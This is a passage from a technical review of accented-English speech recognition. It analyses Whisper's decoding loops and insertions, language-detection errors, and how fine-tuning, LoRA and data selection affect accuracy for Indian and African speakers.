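The decoder may complete a familiar phrase instead of transcribing the words spoken. When one Indian speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", Whisper-large-v3 wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The two sentences sound somewhat alike. Because the second is ordinary English, someone who saw only the transcript would have no reason to doubt it.

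The decoder may also fall into a loop. For a ten-word sentence about an officer called Boyd, Whisper-large-v3 wrote "the 1st day of the 1st day of" and kept going. Once a phrase has appeared twice, the most likely continuation is to repeat it again, and every repeat strengthens the pattern. The loop stops only when the decoder produces its end marker or reaches a length limit, which was 440 tokens in this study. A CTC model can't run on like this because it writes at most one symbol per frame of audio.

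In transcribing 5,154 words read by Indian speakers, Whisper-large-v3 added 495 words that they had not said, which made up half of its errors. It added only about 1% for American speakers, and Ginjala and colleagues conclude that the model has a hallucination problem specific to certain accents.

The numbers also fit a much simpler explanation: most of the added words came from one clip. A single loop that ran to the length limit would add more than 400 words. The team classed 236 of the added words as function words and 213 as repetitions, and a loop of "the 1st day of" would split about evenly between those two classes. The team estimated the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the 511 clips with replacement and recalculating the WER, which ranged from 9.5% to 43.5%. One clip with over 400 added words would produce roughly that range, since a sample that missed it would give about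 10% and a sample that included it four times would give about 44%.

Not counting inserted words, Whisper's error rate on the Indian clips falls from 14.4% for small to 11.7% for medium and 9.4% for large-v3. On Fair-Speech, the same models' WERs for people whose first language is Hindi fall from 9.4% to 4.0% and 2.6%. These speakers live in the United States and may have milder accents, but their results give no sign that larger Whisper models handle Indian speech worse.

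The study's results with inserted silence look equally fragile. When the team added silence equal to 75% of the recordings' length, Whisper-large-v3's WER fell from 19.2% to 14.5% on Indian speakers but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% on speakers from England. Two loops would be enough to explain that rise. The paper's most striking result, a 4.64-fold increase in Whisper-small's accent ratio after a smaller amount of silence, comes from the 51 African clips. These contain only about 520 words, so one loop could have caused the increase.

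Looping is still a weakness of Whisper. In another test, the team blanked out 30% of each Fair-Speech recording. Whisper-small then added 51,797 words, far too many to come from a handful of clips, and 86% of them were repetitions. Whisper-large-v3 added 10,365 words and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B only 1,353. The study used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next piece of text. OpenAI's own program for running Whisper tries again when it detects heavy repetition in the output, so ordinary users should see fewer loops.

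Some developers have gone back to models without a language-model decoder, mainly for speed. These models also can't get stuck repeating the same output. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) reports that a CTC model from IBM came within 0.7% of the most accurate system in its comparison, which used a language model.

### Does compressing the audio widen the gap?

Ginjala and colleagues propose that accent fairness depends on how heavily a model compresses the audio before it reaches the decoder. An encoder turns the audio into a series of vectors, and a connecting network may merge several of them into one. When each vector covers more sound, small differences in pronunciation may be lost, and these could matter most for accents that are rare in the training data. They rate Qwen3-ASR's compression as low, Canary-Qwen's as medium and Granite's as high. Among the models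 of similar size, the accent ratios rise in the same order, from 1.82 to 2.00 to 3.30.

The developers' descriptions do not support this ranking. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder that produces 12.5 vectors per second. The model card for NVIDIA's *Canary-Qwen-2.5B* (2025) gives the same rate, so "low" and "medium" compression are equal by this measure. Granite passes on 10 vectors per second, only a fifth fewer. Whisper's decoder receives 50 per second, and all three Whisper models had ratios above 3.

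Granite does use a different kind of connecting network, a Q-former, in which a few trained query vectors extract information from each short window of sound. *Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a plain two-layer network that reduced the number of vectors by the same factor. On Common Voice, the WER was 9.6% with the Q-former and 10.4% with the plain network. The test did not separate accents, but these results do not suggest that the Q-former discards useful detail.

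The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is the WER of the best group. For Granite-Speech-2B, that group is the Canadians, who contributed 99 clips. Granite-Speech-2B made roughly 30 errors on them and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made about 45, and this small difference makes Granite-Speech-2B look much less fair. Comparing Indian speakers with the far larger American group reverses the order. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's WER is about 1.35 times as high for Indian speakers as for Americans, compared with about 1.2 times for Canary-Qwen and both Granite models.

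The models differ far more in training data than in compression. Alibaba trained Qwen3-ASR's encoder on about 40 million hours of speech with machine-made transcripts. Canary-Qwen's training set had 234,500 hours, including Singapore's National Speech Corpus, and Granite's had about 60,000. Both sets also included earlier releases of Common Voice, so they may contain some of the test speakers. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of design and training data.

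Training may also explain why Qwen3-ASR rarely loops when part of the audio is missing. Its developers trained it on recordings without speech, for which the correct output is an empty transcript, and then used reinforcement learning on about 50,000 clips, partly to make its transcripts more stable. To determine the role of compression, researchers would need to train several versions of one recogniser on the same speech with different numbers of vectors per second.

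*Hearing to Translate* (2025), a comparison of speech translation systems, gives some independent support to the broader idea that the encoder matters more than the size of the language model. It attributes robustness to accents mainly to the speech encoder. Most of the systems it tested that feed speech directly to a large language model performed poorly on unfamiliar accents.

### English mistaken for another language

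Ginjala and colleagues specified English as the language for every Whisper and Qwen model. Without that instruction, Whisper first predicts a language tag, and a wrong tag can ruin the whole transcript. Feng, Tan and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition*, counted how often Whisper-small correctly identified English in 1,000 clips of each accent.

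| Accent | Identified as English |
|---|---|
| United States | 98.5% |
| India and South Asia | 96.7% |
| Southern Africa | 83.1% |
| Singapore | 75.2% |
| Philippines | 74.5% |
| Malaysia | 61.4% |

If a wrong language tag makes every word in a clip wrong, language detection errors add about 2 points to the gap between Indian and American speakers, and about 15 points to the gap between southern African and American speakers. The comparison has no Nigerian group. Feng and colleagues describe a case from Singapore in which a man playing a hotel guest spoke English to a concierge and Whisper produced a repetitive, meaningless sentence in Malay or Indonesian.

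Their remedy leaves Whisper unchanged. It averages the encoder's output over the whole clip into a single vector and passes this to a small classifier, which picks the language. The decoder then starts from that language's tag. The "convex" in the title refers to how the classifier learns. In a convex problem, any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one overall, whereas ordinary neural-network training can end in a poor solution if the settings are wrong. Training the classifier took about a minute, compared with 18 minutes for fine-tuning Whisper-small.

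On a test covering English, Chinese, Indonesian, Malay and Hindi, the classifier raised Whisper-large-v3's language-detection accuracy from 80.3% to 98.1% and lowered its WER from 40.4% to 28.6%. Little of this gain came from the convex method itself, since an ordinary small neural network trained on the same vectors reached 96.1% accuracy and a WER of 29.3%. Both classifiers had an easier task than Whisper's own detector, because they chose among five languages and Whisper chooses among about a hundred.

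When a service knows that its callers speak English, it can set the language to English. The language classifier is more useful where callers may use any of several languages. Newer models may need it less. In Alibaba's tests on multilingual recordings, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B identified the language correctly 97.9% of the time and Whisper-large-v3 94.1%, though these tests did not look at accents. But language detection still fails in commercial services. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested 14 systems on telephone conversations in Indian languages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini Transcribe had an error rate of 295.9% in Gujarati. They attribute results like this to failed language detection and hallucination.

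### More speech and more varied speech

Newer recognisers have also been trained on far more speech. Experiments by Aksënova and colleagues in 2022 suggest that variety matters as well as quantity. Pretraining on YouTube audio lowered their recogniser's WER on speakers of some 200 first languages by 3.5 points, but pretraining on audiobooks alone lowered it by 2.8, so most of that gain did not require varied speech. The difference was larger for African American speakers in Atlanta. Audiobooks lowered their WER only from 17.5% to 16.8%, while YouTube audio lowered it to 14.2%.

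Aksënova and colleagues also added about 100,000 hours of synthetic speech to a million hours of YouTube audio. WER fell by 0.7 points in Atlanta and Washington but rose by 0.4 points in Princeville, North Carolina, where the speech differed most from standard American English. Their synthesiser was trained on audiobook recordings, so the synthetic speech probably added new words but few new accents.

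Newer models trained on far larger speech collections can make fewer errors on accented English. Alibaba tested Qwen3-ASR-1.7B on its own recordings of English conversations in 16 accents and found an average WER of 16.1%, compared with 21.3% for Whisper-large-v3, 23.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28.6% for GPT-4o Transcribe. On LibriSpeech's clean audiobook recordings, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was no better than Whisper, at 1.6% against 1.5%. Qwen3-ASR therefore improves on Whisper on harder speech, but an average over 16 accents can hide a bad result on any one accent.

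The way developers build these collections could also limit accuracy on some accents. Nobody can transcribe tens of millions of hours by hand, so existing recognisers do most of it. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), on a later model from Alibaba, names Whisper-large-v3 as one of three recognisers that transcribed speech for training the encoder. Whisper's mistakes on Nigerian English could therefore become training targets. For a later stage of training, Alibaba had another recogniser transcribe the speech again and removed every clip on which its output differed from the existing transcript by more than 30%. This removes bad transcripts, but it probably also removes a good deal of speech in accents that this recogniser handles badly. Many Nigerian clips would fall near the cut-off at the error rates that general recognisers have on Nigerian English.

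Developers can correct such an imbalance. Alibaba rebalanced its training data to better cover the 16 Chinese dialects its model supports. The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar step for a recogniser built on a Tencent language model. The developers pretrained the encoder on tens of millions of hours of speech, mainly in Mandarin and English, then continued training on a mixture with a larger share of Chinese dialects. The same method should work for varieties of English, given enough recordings.

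### What is left of the gap for Indian and African speakers

On clean Common Voice recordings, the WER gap between Indian and American speakers is 6.1 points for Whisper-small, 2.0 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and 1.3 for Canary-Qwen. When Ginjala and colleagues added noise at a 10-decibel signal-to-noise ratio (a tenth of the power of the speech), Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian speakers and from 5.8% to 7.4% for Americans, which nearly doubled the gap to 3.9 points. The accent ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.96, partly because the WER for the 99 Canadian clips fell from 4.6% to 3.9%, which must be chance. Recognition of Indian English is therefore close to solved for fluent readers in a quiet room, but error rates are much higher on real psychiatric interviews, which are closer to ordinary use.

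The African figures in the same study can't support a conclusion. With 51 clips, the margin of error for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B runs from 4.8% to 12.4%, and for Whisper-large-v3 from 6.5% to 21.8%. The clips may not include any Nigerians, since Common Voice's standard accent label for the region covers southern Africa.

Synthetic voices don't make up for the missing evidence. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that two recent speech models transcribed six synthesised accents with word error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%. But when the researchers asked three such models to name the speaker's accent, 95% of the answers were mainstream American, so the synthetic accents may have been faint.

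Ashungafac and colleagues' tests on the African speech in AfriSpeech-200 provide much better evidence. Canary-Qwen's WER was 3.4 points higher than Whisper-large-v3's, and Granite-Speech-2B's was 7.9 points higher, although both models beat Whisper on the American audiobooks in LibriSpeech. GPT-4o Transcribe was less than 2 points better than Whisper. Among the general systems, only Mistral's Voxtral showed clear progress, and it still got one word in five wrong.

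## What does fine-tuning on accented speech gain, and what does it lose?

Fine-tuning trains an existing recogniser further on new recordings, and it usually cuts errors a good deal on similar speech. In a 2023 experiment on African English, it lowered the word error rate (WER) of Whisper-medium from 33.2% to 21.6%. Part of that gain came from learning the vocabulary and writing conventions of the test, not the accents. The tuned model also became much worse on American audiobooks and somewhat worse on several southern African accents. Methods that change the model less, such as LoRA, can keep most of the gain while losing less accuracy on other speech.

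### Adding pronunciations to a dictionary

Older recognisers stored pronunciations in a dictionary that people could edit. It listed each word as a string of phones (individual speech sounds), and an acoustic model scored how well each slice of audio matched each phone. An American dictionary gives "zero" the vowel of "see" and a final "oh". A Nigerian pronunciation with the vowel of "bet" and a weak final "uh" matches that entry badly, so the easiest fix was to add it as a second entry.

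Amuda, Boril and colleagues (2014, first presented in 2010) tried this in *Engineering Analysis and Recognition of Nigerian English*, using a recogniser trained on TIMIT, a corpus of American dialects. The task was small. People at the University of Ilorin, mostly students, recorded 30 different words, and the test set contains 1,490 spoken words from nine speakers. Two phoneticians listened to some of the recordings and wrote down how the speakers pronounced each word.

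The team also adapted the acoustic model, using recordings of 32 other speakers. The model describes each phone partly by average sound measurements. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) adaptation moves each old average μ₀ towards x̄, the average in the new recordings:

$$\mu=\frac{\tau\,\mu_0+n\,\bar{x}}{\tau+n}$$

Here *n* is the number of new slices of that phone, and τ sets how much weight the old average gets. If a phone has few new examples, its average barely changes.

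| Dictionary | Acoustic model | WER |
|---|---|---|
| American | American | 51.0% |
| American and Nigerian | American | 48.5% |
| American | adapted | 19.5% |
| American and Nigerian | adapted | 14.0% |

Adapting the acoustic model cut the word error rate (WER) by 31.5 percentage points, while the extra dictionary entries cut it by only 2.5 points by themselves and 5.5 points after adaptation. But the adaptation recordings contained the same 30 words as the test and came from the same laboratory, where speakers talked into a telephone mouthpiece. Amuda and colleagues warn that some of the improvement may be adaptation to the recording conditions. Adapting only the consonants lowered the WER from 48.5% to 28.2%, while adapting only the vowels lowered it to 45.1%. This result adds to that suspicion because the largest mergers in Nigerian English are among vowels.

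### What happens in fine-tuning

Whisper and its successors store pronunciation information across hundreds of millions of weights, the numbers set during training, rather than in a dictionary that can be edited. Changing it therefore means training the models again.

Suppose a Yoruba speaker says "she is tall and thin" with a "t" in "thin". The program runs the clip through the recogniser and looks up the probability that the decoder gives to each piece of the correct text. The loss is large when those probabilities are low:

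$$L(W)=-\sum_{u}\log p_W(y_u\mid y_1,\dots,y_{u-1},X)$$

The program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla L(W)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for each batch of clips, usually going through the whole collection several times, and engineers often end training when errors on a separate validation set stop falling.

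The training loss measures errors only on the new accented clips. If an update improves recognition of "thin" as people say it in Lagos but worsens recognition of "thin" as people say it in Ohio, the loss still falls, and training does not correct the harm. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

### The AfriSpeech-200 experiment

Olatunji and colleagues fine-tuned two recognisers, Whisper-medium and XLSR-53, a CTC model with some prior English training. They used the 58,000 training clips of AfriSpeech-200, their collection of African English read aloud. They trained one version of each model on the general sentences, one on the clinical sentences and one on both, with ten passes through the clips.

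| Model | General sentences | Clinical sentences | Whole African test set | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, untuned | 27.6% | 39.2% | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| tuned on general | 18.6% | 52.5% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| tuned on clinical | 46.4% | 26.6% | 36.8% | 56.8% |
| tuned on both | 19.2% | 24.2% | 21.6% | 41.8% |
| XLSR-53, untuned | 50.6% | 65.0% | 57.6% | 10.0% |
| tuned on general | 23.6% | 46.8% | 34.9% | 25.3% |
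| tuned on clinical | 42.4% | 30.8% | 36.8% | 41.5% |
| tuned on both | 27.9% | 30.8% | 29.3% | 31.4% |

Fine-tuning on everything worked well for both models. The result was very good for its time and remains fairly competitive. In 2025, Mistral's Voxtral roughly matched it without fine-tuning, at 20.2% under more forgiving scoring.

Fine-tuning Whisper on one kind of sentence made it worse on the African test set as a whole. After training on general sentences alone, its WER on clinical sentences rose from 39.2% to 52.5%. Both kinds of sentence cover the same range of accents, so if Whisper had mainly been learning accents, its clinical WER should have fallen too. Any gain from learning accents was smaller than the loss on medical language. The same training cut XLSR-53's clinical WER from 65.0% to 46.8%, so that model did learn something that carried over to clinical sentences. It had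 started from a much higher error rate and had more to learn, including how to write digits.

Learning the transcript style probably accounts for some of the gain in both models. Speakers read punctuation marks aloud, while the transcripts contain the marks themselves. A doctor reading "No fever, no cough." would say "no fever comma no cough full stop". A recogniser that writes out "comma" and "full stop" adds three words to a four-word sentence, which gives a WER of 75% if the scoring ignores punctuation marks. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the mark when it hears its name. That is useful for dictation, but it would lower the error rate just as much for American speakers who read punctuation aloud.

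The gains on unseen accents also suggest that learning particular accents was not the main benefit. Olatunji and colleagues report a relative improvement of 44.4% on unseen accents, and the average WER across the twenty largest unseen groups fell from about 44% to 23%. If learning particular accents were the main benefit, the accents with the most training speech should have improved more, but the relative improvement was about a third for Yoruba and Hausa speakers and two fifths for Igbo speakers. Features that many Nigerian accents share could explain part of the gain on unseen accents, and so could the shared sentence templates, punctuation rules and recording software.

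Some of these accents were also not really unseen. Speakers in one group gave their accent as "Yoruba, hausa", and the training set has more than 14,000 Yoruba clips and 5,000 Hausa clips. That group had the largest relative gain of the twenty, from 46.2% to 13.3%. "Ijaw(nembe)" counts as unseen although both Ijaw and Nembe speakers are in the training set.

Fine-tuning cut Whisper's WER on the Bini clips from 83.0% to 41.2%. Mismatched transcripts therefore can't be the only problem with those clips, since tuning wouldn't make a recogniser's output match the wrong text.

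### Accents that got worse

For some accents the tuned Whisper made more errors than the original. The table compares them with the largest groups in the test set.

| Accent label | Test clips | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 575 | 32.7% | 21.8% |
| Swahili | 485 | 19.2% | 18.1% |
| Igbo | 319 | 33.8% | 19.7% |
| Hausa | 168 | 35.8% | 24.3% |
| Zulu | 156 | 22.3% | 23.7% |
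| Setswana | 96 | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| isiZulu | 88 | 18.2% | 20.6% |
| Afrikaans | 49 | 14.2% | 21.1% |
| Tswana | 34 | 18.4% | 24.1% |
| Kiswahili | 16 | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Kinyarwanda | 14 | 21.6% | 31.1% |

Setswana and Tswana are the same language, as are Zulu and isiZulu. The error rate rose under both names for each language, so chance is a less likely explanation. Kiswahili is another name for Swahili, and its small rise is negligible next to the improvement in the much larger Swahili group. The Kinyarwanda figure is based on 14 clips.

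None of the accents that got worse is Nigerian, while about two thirds of the clips in the collection are. Lack of training speech does not fully explain the losses. Afrikaans speakers contributed 1,911 training clips and got worse results, while Idoma speakers, from Nigeria, contributed 1,767 and their error rate fell from 38.4% to 24.3%. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that Whisper's original training data may have included a lot of speech in the accents that got worse. The error rates before tuning fit that idea, since most of these accents started near or below 20%, which left less room for improvement and more accuracy to lose.

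Tuning narrowed the gap between Yoruba and Afrikaans speakers from 18.5 points to 0.7, but 6.9 points of that change came from worse results for Afrikaans speakers, which the accent gap alone does not show. Other accents remain far apart. The model card for *whisper small afrispeech*, a smaller Whisper tuned on the same collection, lists error rates from about 8% to 62% across accents.

### Forgetting, or a change of format?

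Whisper-medium's WER on LibriSpeech rose from 16.6% to 41.8% after tuning on both kinds of sentence. Formatting differences had already inflated the untuned figure, so a change in format could in principle explain the rise.

Reading punctuation aloud can't explain the added errors on LibriSpeech. Nobody says "comma" in an audiobook, so a model that writes commas only when the word is spoken would leave them out, which would bring its text closer to LibriSpeech's unpunctuated transcripts. Digits and medical abbreviations could add errors, but they are unlikely to add 25 points in novels. The model tuned on clinical sentences also had a much higher error rate on LibriSpeech than the one tuned on general sentences (56.8% against 35.1%), although speakers followed the same punctuation rules for both. Clinical text has more numbers and abbreviations, but it is also further from the language of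 novels, so forgetting would produce this gap too.

The training settings may have made the forgetting worse. The learning rate for Whisper appears in print as "2.5e4", which must mean 0.00025. A later study of accented speech, *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition* (Bagat, Illina and Vincent, 2025), used one twenty-fifth of that rate and three passes through the data instead of ten. Fine-tuning all the weights of Whisper-small this way raised its WER on LibriSpeech by only 2.1 points, from 5.8% to 7.9%. So fine-tuning on accented speech causes some forgetting, but a rise of 25 points is not typical. Rescoring the original and tuned versions of Whisper-medium with full text normalisation would show how much of that rise was real.

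Forgetting can also affect skills that an error rate on clean audiobooks doesn't measure. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) reports that models tuned on British regional speech made errors that the original Whisper had not. The tuned models apparently became more literal, writing what a word sounded like where the original used context to choose the right one. This is a risk for Nigerian and Indian English, where merged sounds make the recogniser more dependent on context.

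Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at recognizing silence. Whisper has a special marker for audio without speech, and *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports that the original model gave it a probability above 90% on silent input. After tuning, the probability fell to 8.8%, and the model began filling the silence at the start of clips with common phrases from its training text, such as the German for "it is". The training clips typically started with 0.04 seconds of silence and the test clips with 1.92 seconds. Cutting the silence at the start to 0.3 seconds lowered the WER from 30.5% to 27.3%. Tuning on any collection of tightly trimmed English clips could have the same effect.

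### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of them. Most of the corrections go into the attention layers, where the network combines information from different moments of the audio or different pieces of text. If W is one of the weight matrices there, the adapted matrix is

$$W'=W+\frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

A and B are the new matrices, *r* is their rank and *a* is a scaling factor. In the largest Whisper models, W is a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix with 1,638,400 weights. With rank 32, B is 1,280 by 32 and A is 32 by 1,280, so training changes 81,920 numbers, 5% as many as W contains. B normally starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original.

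The small rank limits the damage to recognition of standard English, as well as the computation required. The matrix A reduces each input vector from 1,280 numbers to 32, and the correction depends only on those 32. If all 32 are zero, the layer's output is the same as before fine-tuning. But standard and accented English share most of their sounds and words, so in practice the correction affects both.

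Engineers often set the scaling factor *a* to twice the rank, which doubles the correction, but *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* advises against doing this with Whisper.

Bagat and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on L2-ARCTIC, a set of recordings in which 24 people, whose first languages are Hindi and five others, each read the same sentences for about an hour. Every test used a speaker and sentences that were not in the training set.

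| Whisper-small | Weights trained | Accented speech (L2-ARCTIC) | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 12.2% | 7.9% |
| LoRA, two matrices per attention layer | 0.73% | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| LoRA, four matrices per attention layer | 1.44% | 13.5% | 7.2% |

The smaller LoRA achieved almost all of the gain of full fine-tuning with about a quarter of the loss on LibriSpeech. The larger one was worse on both tests, so using LoRA does not guarantee this result, and the choice of matrices needs checking. Combining several LoRA modules, one per accent, did slightly better than either, with 11.8% on accented speech and 5.8% on LibriSpeech.

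The gains in this experiment are at most 2 points, compared with 11.6 points for Whisper-medium on AfriSpeech-200. The L2-ARCTIC sentences are plain English from old books, without drug names or spoken punctuation, and the models were trained on about 17 hours of speech, not 173. The smaller gains may be closer to what fine-tuning achieves on accent alone, at least with a modest amount of speech.

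When Bagat and colleagues left one accent out of training and tested Whisper on it, full fine-tuning gave worse results than no tuning. LoRA improved the results for every left-out accent except Hindi. Tuning on Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese accents apparently did little to help Whisper recognize Hindi-accented English.

LoRA also makes forgetting reversible if the correction stays separate from the original weights. A service that knows where a caller comes from can apply the matching correction and leave it out for everyone else. *Beyond WER* (2026) trains a separate LoRA correction for each region, including one for Indian English.

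### How far LoRA protects a model

Xiao, Mahmudi and colleagues (2026) tested LoRA on a harder case in *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition*. They tuned Whisper-small on Lelepa, a language of Vanuatu for which they had 3.55 hours of speech. They then measured the model's English on LibriSpeech by character error rate (CER), which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words.

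| Part of the model trained | Lelepa (CER) | English (WER) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.7% |
| All weights | 27.3% | 26.2% |
| LoRA, encoder and decoder | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| LoRA, decoder only | 34.7% | 18.3% |
| LoRA, encoder only | 29.9% | 31.3% |

Another table in the paper gives 18.9% instead of 21.2% for English after LoRA on the whole model. By either figure, LoRA cut the damage to English by roughly half or more. Changing only the decoder protected English best but taught the model the least Lelepa. Changing only the encoder harmed English the most, even more than training every weight. This matters for accents because a new accent differs mostly in sound, which makes the encoder the natural place to adapt.

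A new language is a far bigger change than a new accent, and the 15.7% for untuned Whisper-small suggests that formatting inflates these English error rates, as it did in the AfriSpeech-200 experiment. So the figures are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how much English accuracy an accent-tuned model would lose.

LoRA did not prevent later adaptations from weakening earlier ones. After a model had learned Nafsan, another language of Vanuatu, and then Lelepa, its WER on Nafsan rose from 53.2% to 84.4%. A fully fine-tuned model retained Nafsan, with a WER of 45.7%, but hardly learned Lelepa. A company that tunes one recogniser first for Nigerian English and later for Indian English could lose part of the first adaptation, and would do better to train on both at once or keep a separate correction for each.

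### Other ways to limit the loss

Knowledge distillation adds a penalty to the loss when the tuned model's probabilities move away from the original model's. This pulls the weights back, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. In the Swiss German work, distillation removed the invented phrases, with none in 5,750 test clips.

Another method changes the weights after training instead of during it. Subtracting the original weights from the tuned ones gives a "task vector", which represents what the tuning changed. Adding only part of it back gives a compromise between the two models:

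$$W=W_{\text{original}}+\lambda\,(W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{original}}),\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

*Rare Word Recognition and Translation Without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector* (2025) applied several merging methods to Whisper models tuned to translate rare words. Merging restored much of the models' ability to transcribe Chinese, which they had lost in tuning. TIES, which drops the smallest weight changes before adding the rest, did best on most of the tests. The study did not test accents, but merging needs no further training, so trying it on an accent-tuned model would take little compute.

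The simplest protection is to keep ordinary speech in the training data. In *Sometin Beta Pass Notin*, Ogun (2026) built a recogniser for Nigerian English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, starting from the encoder of Nvidia's Parakeet. Almost all the Nigerian English came from the 172 training hours of AfriSpeech-200, so Ogun added 2,484 hours of standard English to keep the model from overfitting to that small collection. On Nigerian English recordings from Common Voice, the new model's WER was 19.4%, compared with 25.3% for Parakeet.

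This is one of the few recent results for Nigerian English on recordings from a different source than most of the training speech, which makes the 23% relative gain more convincing than a larger gain on AfriSpeech-200 would be. The model also learned from thousands of hours of speech in Nigerian languages, partly with machine-made transcripts, and Ogun did not measure their contribution separately. The evaluation did not include American or British speech, so it is unclear whether the extra English prevented forgetting. The tuned model did learn to identify the language, labelling all the Nigerian English clips as English, while a general language identifier scored only 20 out of 100 on a measure of the same skill.

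### Tuning on a few hours

Fine-tuning on very small collections often gives the most impressive figures. *PAREDA* contains 3.9 hours of discussions about language-processing research. Its team first tuned four sizes of Whisper on GLOBE, a large collection of sentences read in 164 accents, and then on *PAREDA*.

| Whisper size | Untuned | After GLOBE | After GLOBE and PAREDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 22.2% | 24.0% | 12.9% |
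| Small | 15.0% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 13.5% | 15.8% | 4.5% |
| Large | 15.4% | 16.4% | 4.9% |

Tuning on GLOBE, which covers 164 accents, made every model size worse by 1 to 3 points. Including the right accents did not make up for the mismatch in speech, because the GLOBE sentences are read aloud and the discussions are spontaneous and full of technical terms. The same thing happened to Whisper when it was trained on general sentences and tested on clinical ones.

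The large gains from tuning on *PAREDA* itself do not come mainly from learning accents either. The collection has one Indian, one Australian and one Chinese speaker, so the same people appear in the training and test sets. Whisper learned their voices, the vocabulary of one research field and the transcribers' conventions. Having one speaker per accent also weakens the earlier evidence from this collection that the gap between Indian and Australian speech has almost closed.

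The team then tuned each model on one accent at a time. For the tiny and small models, this was generally worse than tuning on all three, even when the models were tested on the accent they were tuned on. The tiny model's WER on the Indian speaker was 11.9% after tuning on all the speakers and 12.6% after tuning on the Indian speaker alone. Single-accent tuning helped the medium model and had mixed results for the large one.

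These results don't show that mixing accents is better in itself, because the single-accent models had far less training speech. The Indian speaker, for example, recorded 78 minutes, a third of the total. The Indian part of the test set should be about eight minutes long, so a difference of 0.7 points is fewer than ten words.

Small Nigerian studies have similar problems. *EDUSTT* (Ibejih, Oyewusi and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned QuartzNet, a small Nvidia recogniser, on lessons by Nigerian schoolteachers and got a WER of 27%. According to Olatunji and colleagues, the recordings total less than eight hours.

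*Automatic Speech Recognition for Nigerian-Accented English*, a 2023 poster by Babatunde, Akeweje and colleagues, reports a far lower WER. They combined Google's Nigerian recordings with those of Afonja and colleagues, 4,278 files in all. Their tuned QuartzNet had a WER of 8.2% on the test set, against 44.2% for Google's free speech service, but 17.6% on the validation set. The WERs on two random samples of the same recordings should not differ by a factor of two, so the test set was probably very small or unusually easy. Their tuned wav2vec 2.0 also had a WER of 17.6% on the validation set, and 14.9% on the test set.

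The sample transcripts are more informative than the averages. Google's service transcribed the surname "Kperogi" as "where would you" and "Obasanjo's" as "the passengers". The tuned QuartzNet produced "werogi" and "abasajos". Both words are still wrong, so the WER barely reflects the difference, but a Nigerian reader could guess who the sentence is about.

*Nollywood*, the 2024 study of speech in Nigerian films, shows that a gain on one collection of recordings may be worth little on another. It reports tuning XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, on 22 hours from the Nigerian part of the International Corpus of English. The tuned model's WER was about 40% on nine other hours from the corpus. Weilinghoff later measured 29% for an untuned Whisper-large-v3 on recordings from the same project. On the film speech, the tuned model's WER was 231%.

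A better-performing model had a similar problem. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) describes a Whisper-small tuned on radio speech by Southeast Asian controllers and pilots. Its WER was 9.8% on test recordings of such speech and 51.1% on air traffic speech with German, Swiss and French accents. The 51.1% was still the best result of any Whisper-small version in the comparison, so the tuning had not harmed the model on European-accented speech but had helped much less there.

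## Which speech is worth collecting, and can synthetic speech replace it?

Real speech in the target accent is the most useful data a developer can collect. In one experiment on Indian English, 18 minutes of speech in the target accent lowered the word error rate (WER) as much as 80 minutes of mixed Indian accents. If nobody can record the target accent, choosing similar accents instead of random ones improves results by a few percentage points at most. Synthetic speech helps when real recordings are scarce, but it has improved accuracy less than the same amount of real speech, and too much of it can make a recogniser worse.

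### Choosing 20 accents out of 71

Suppose an American company wants its recogniser to work for Ghanaians whose first language is Fante. It cannot find any to record, but it can afford to record speakers of 20 other African accents. Which 20 would help Fante speakers most?

Owodunni, Yadavalli and colleagues (2024), in *AccentFold*, studied this problem experimentally on AfriSpeech-200, the collection of African English read aloud. Its training set covers 71 accents, and another 41 occur only in its test set. For each of the 41, they picked 20 training accents and fine-tuned the multilingual model XLS-R on the speech in those 20.

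To pick them, they trained a network with one encoder and three outputs. One output transcribes the speech, another names the accent, and another labels the sentence as clinical or general. Training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses:

$$L=0.7\,L_{\text{transcription}}+0.2\,L_{\text{accent}}+0.1\,L_{\text{domain}}$$

Because the network has to name the accent, its encoder must keep information that tells accents apart. The team ran every recording through the encoder and took the median of each number in its last layer over all the recordings of an accent. This gives one vector per accent, and the similarity of two accents *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

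$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

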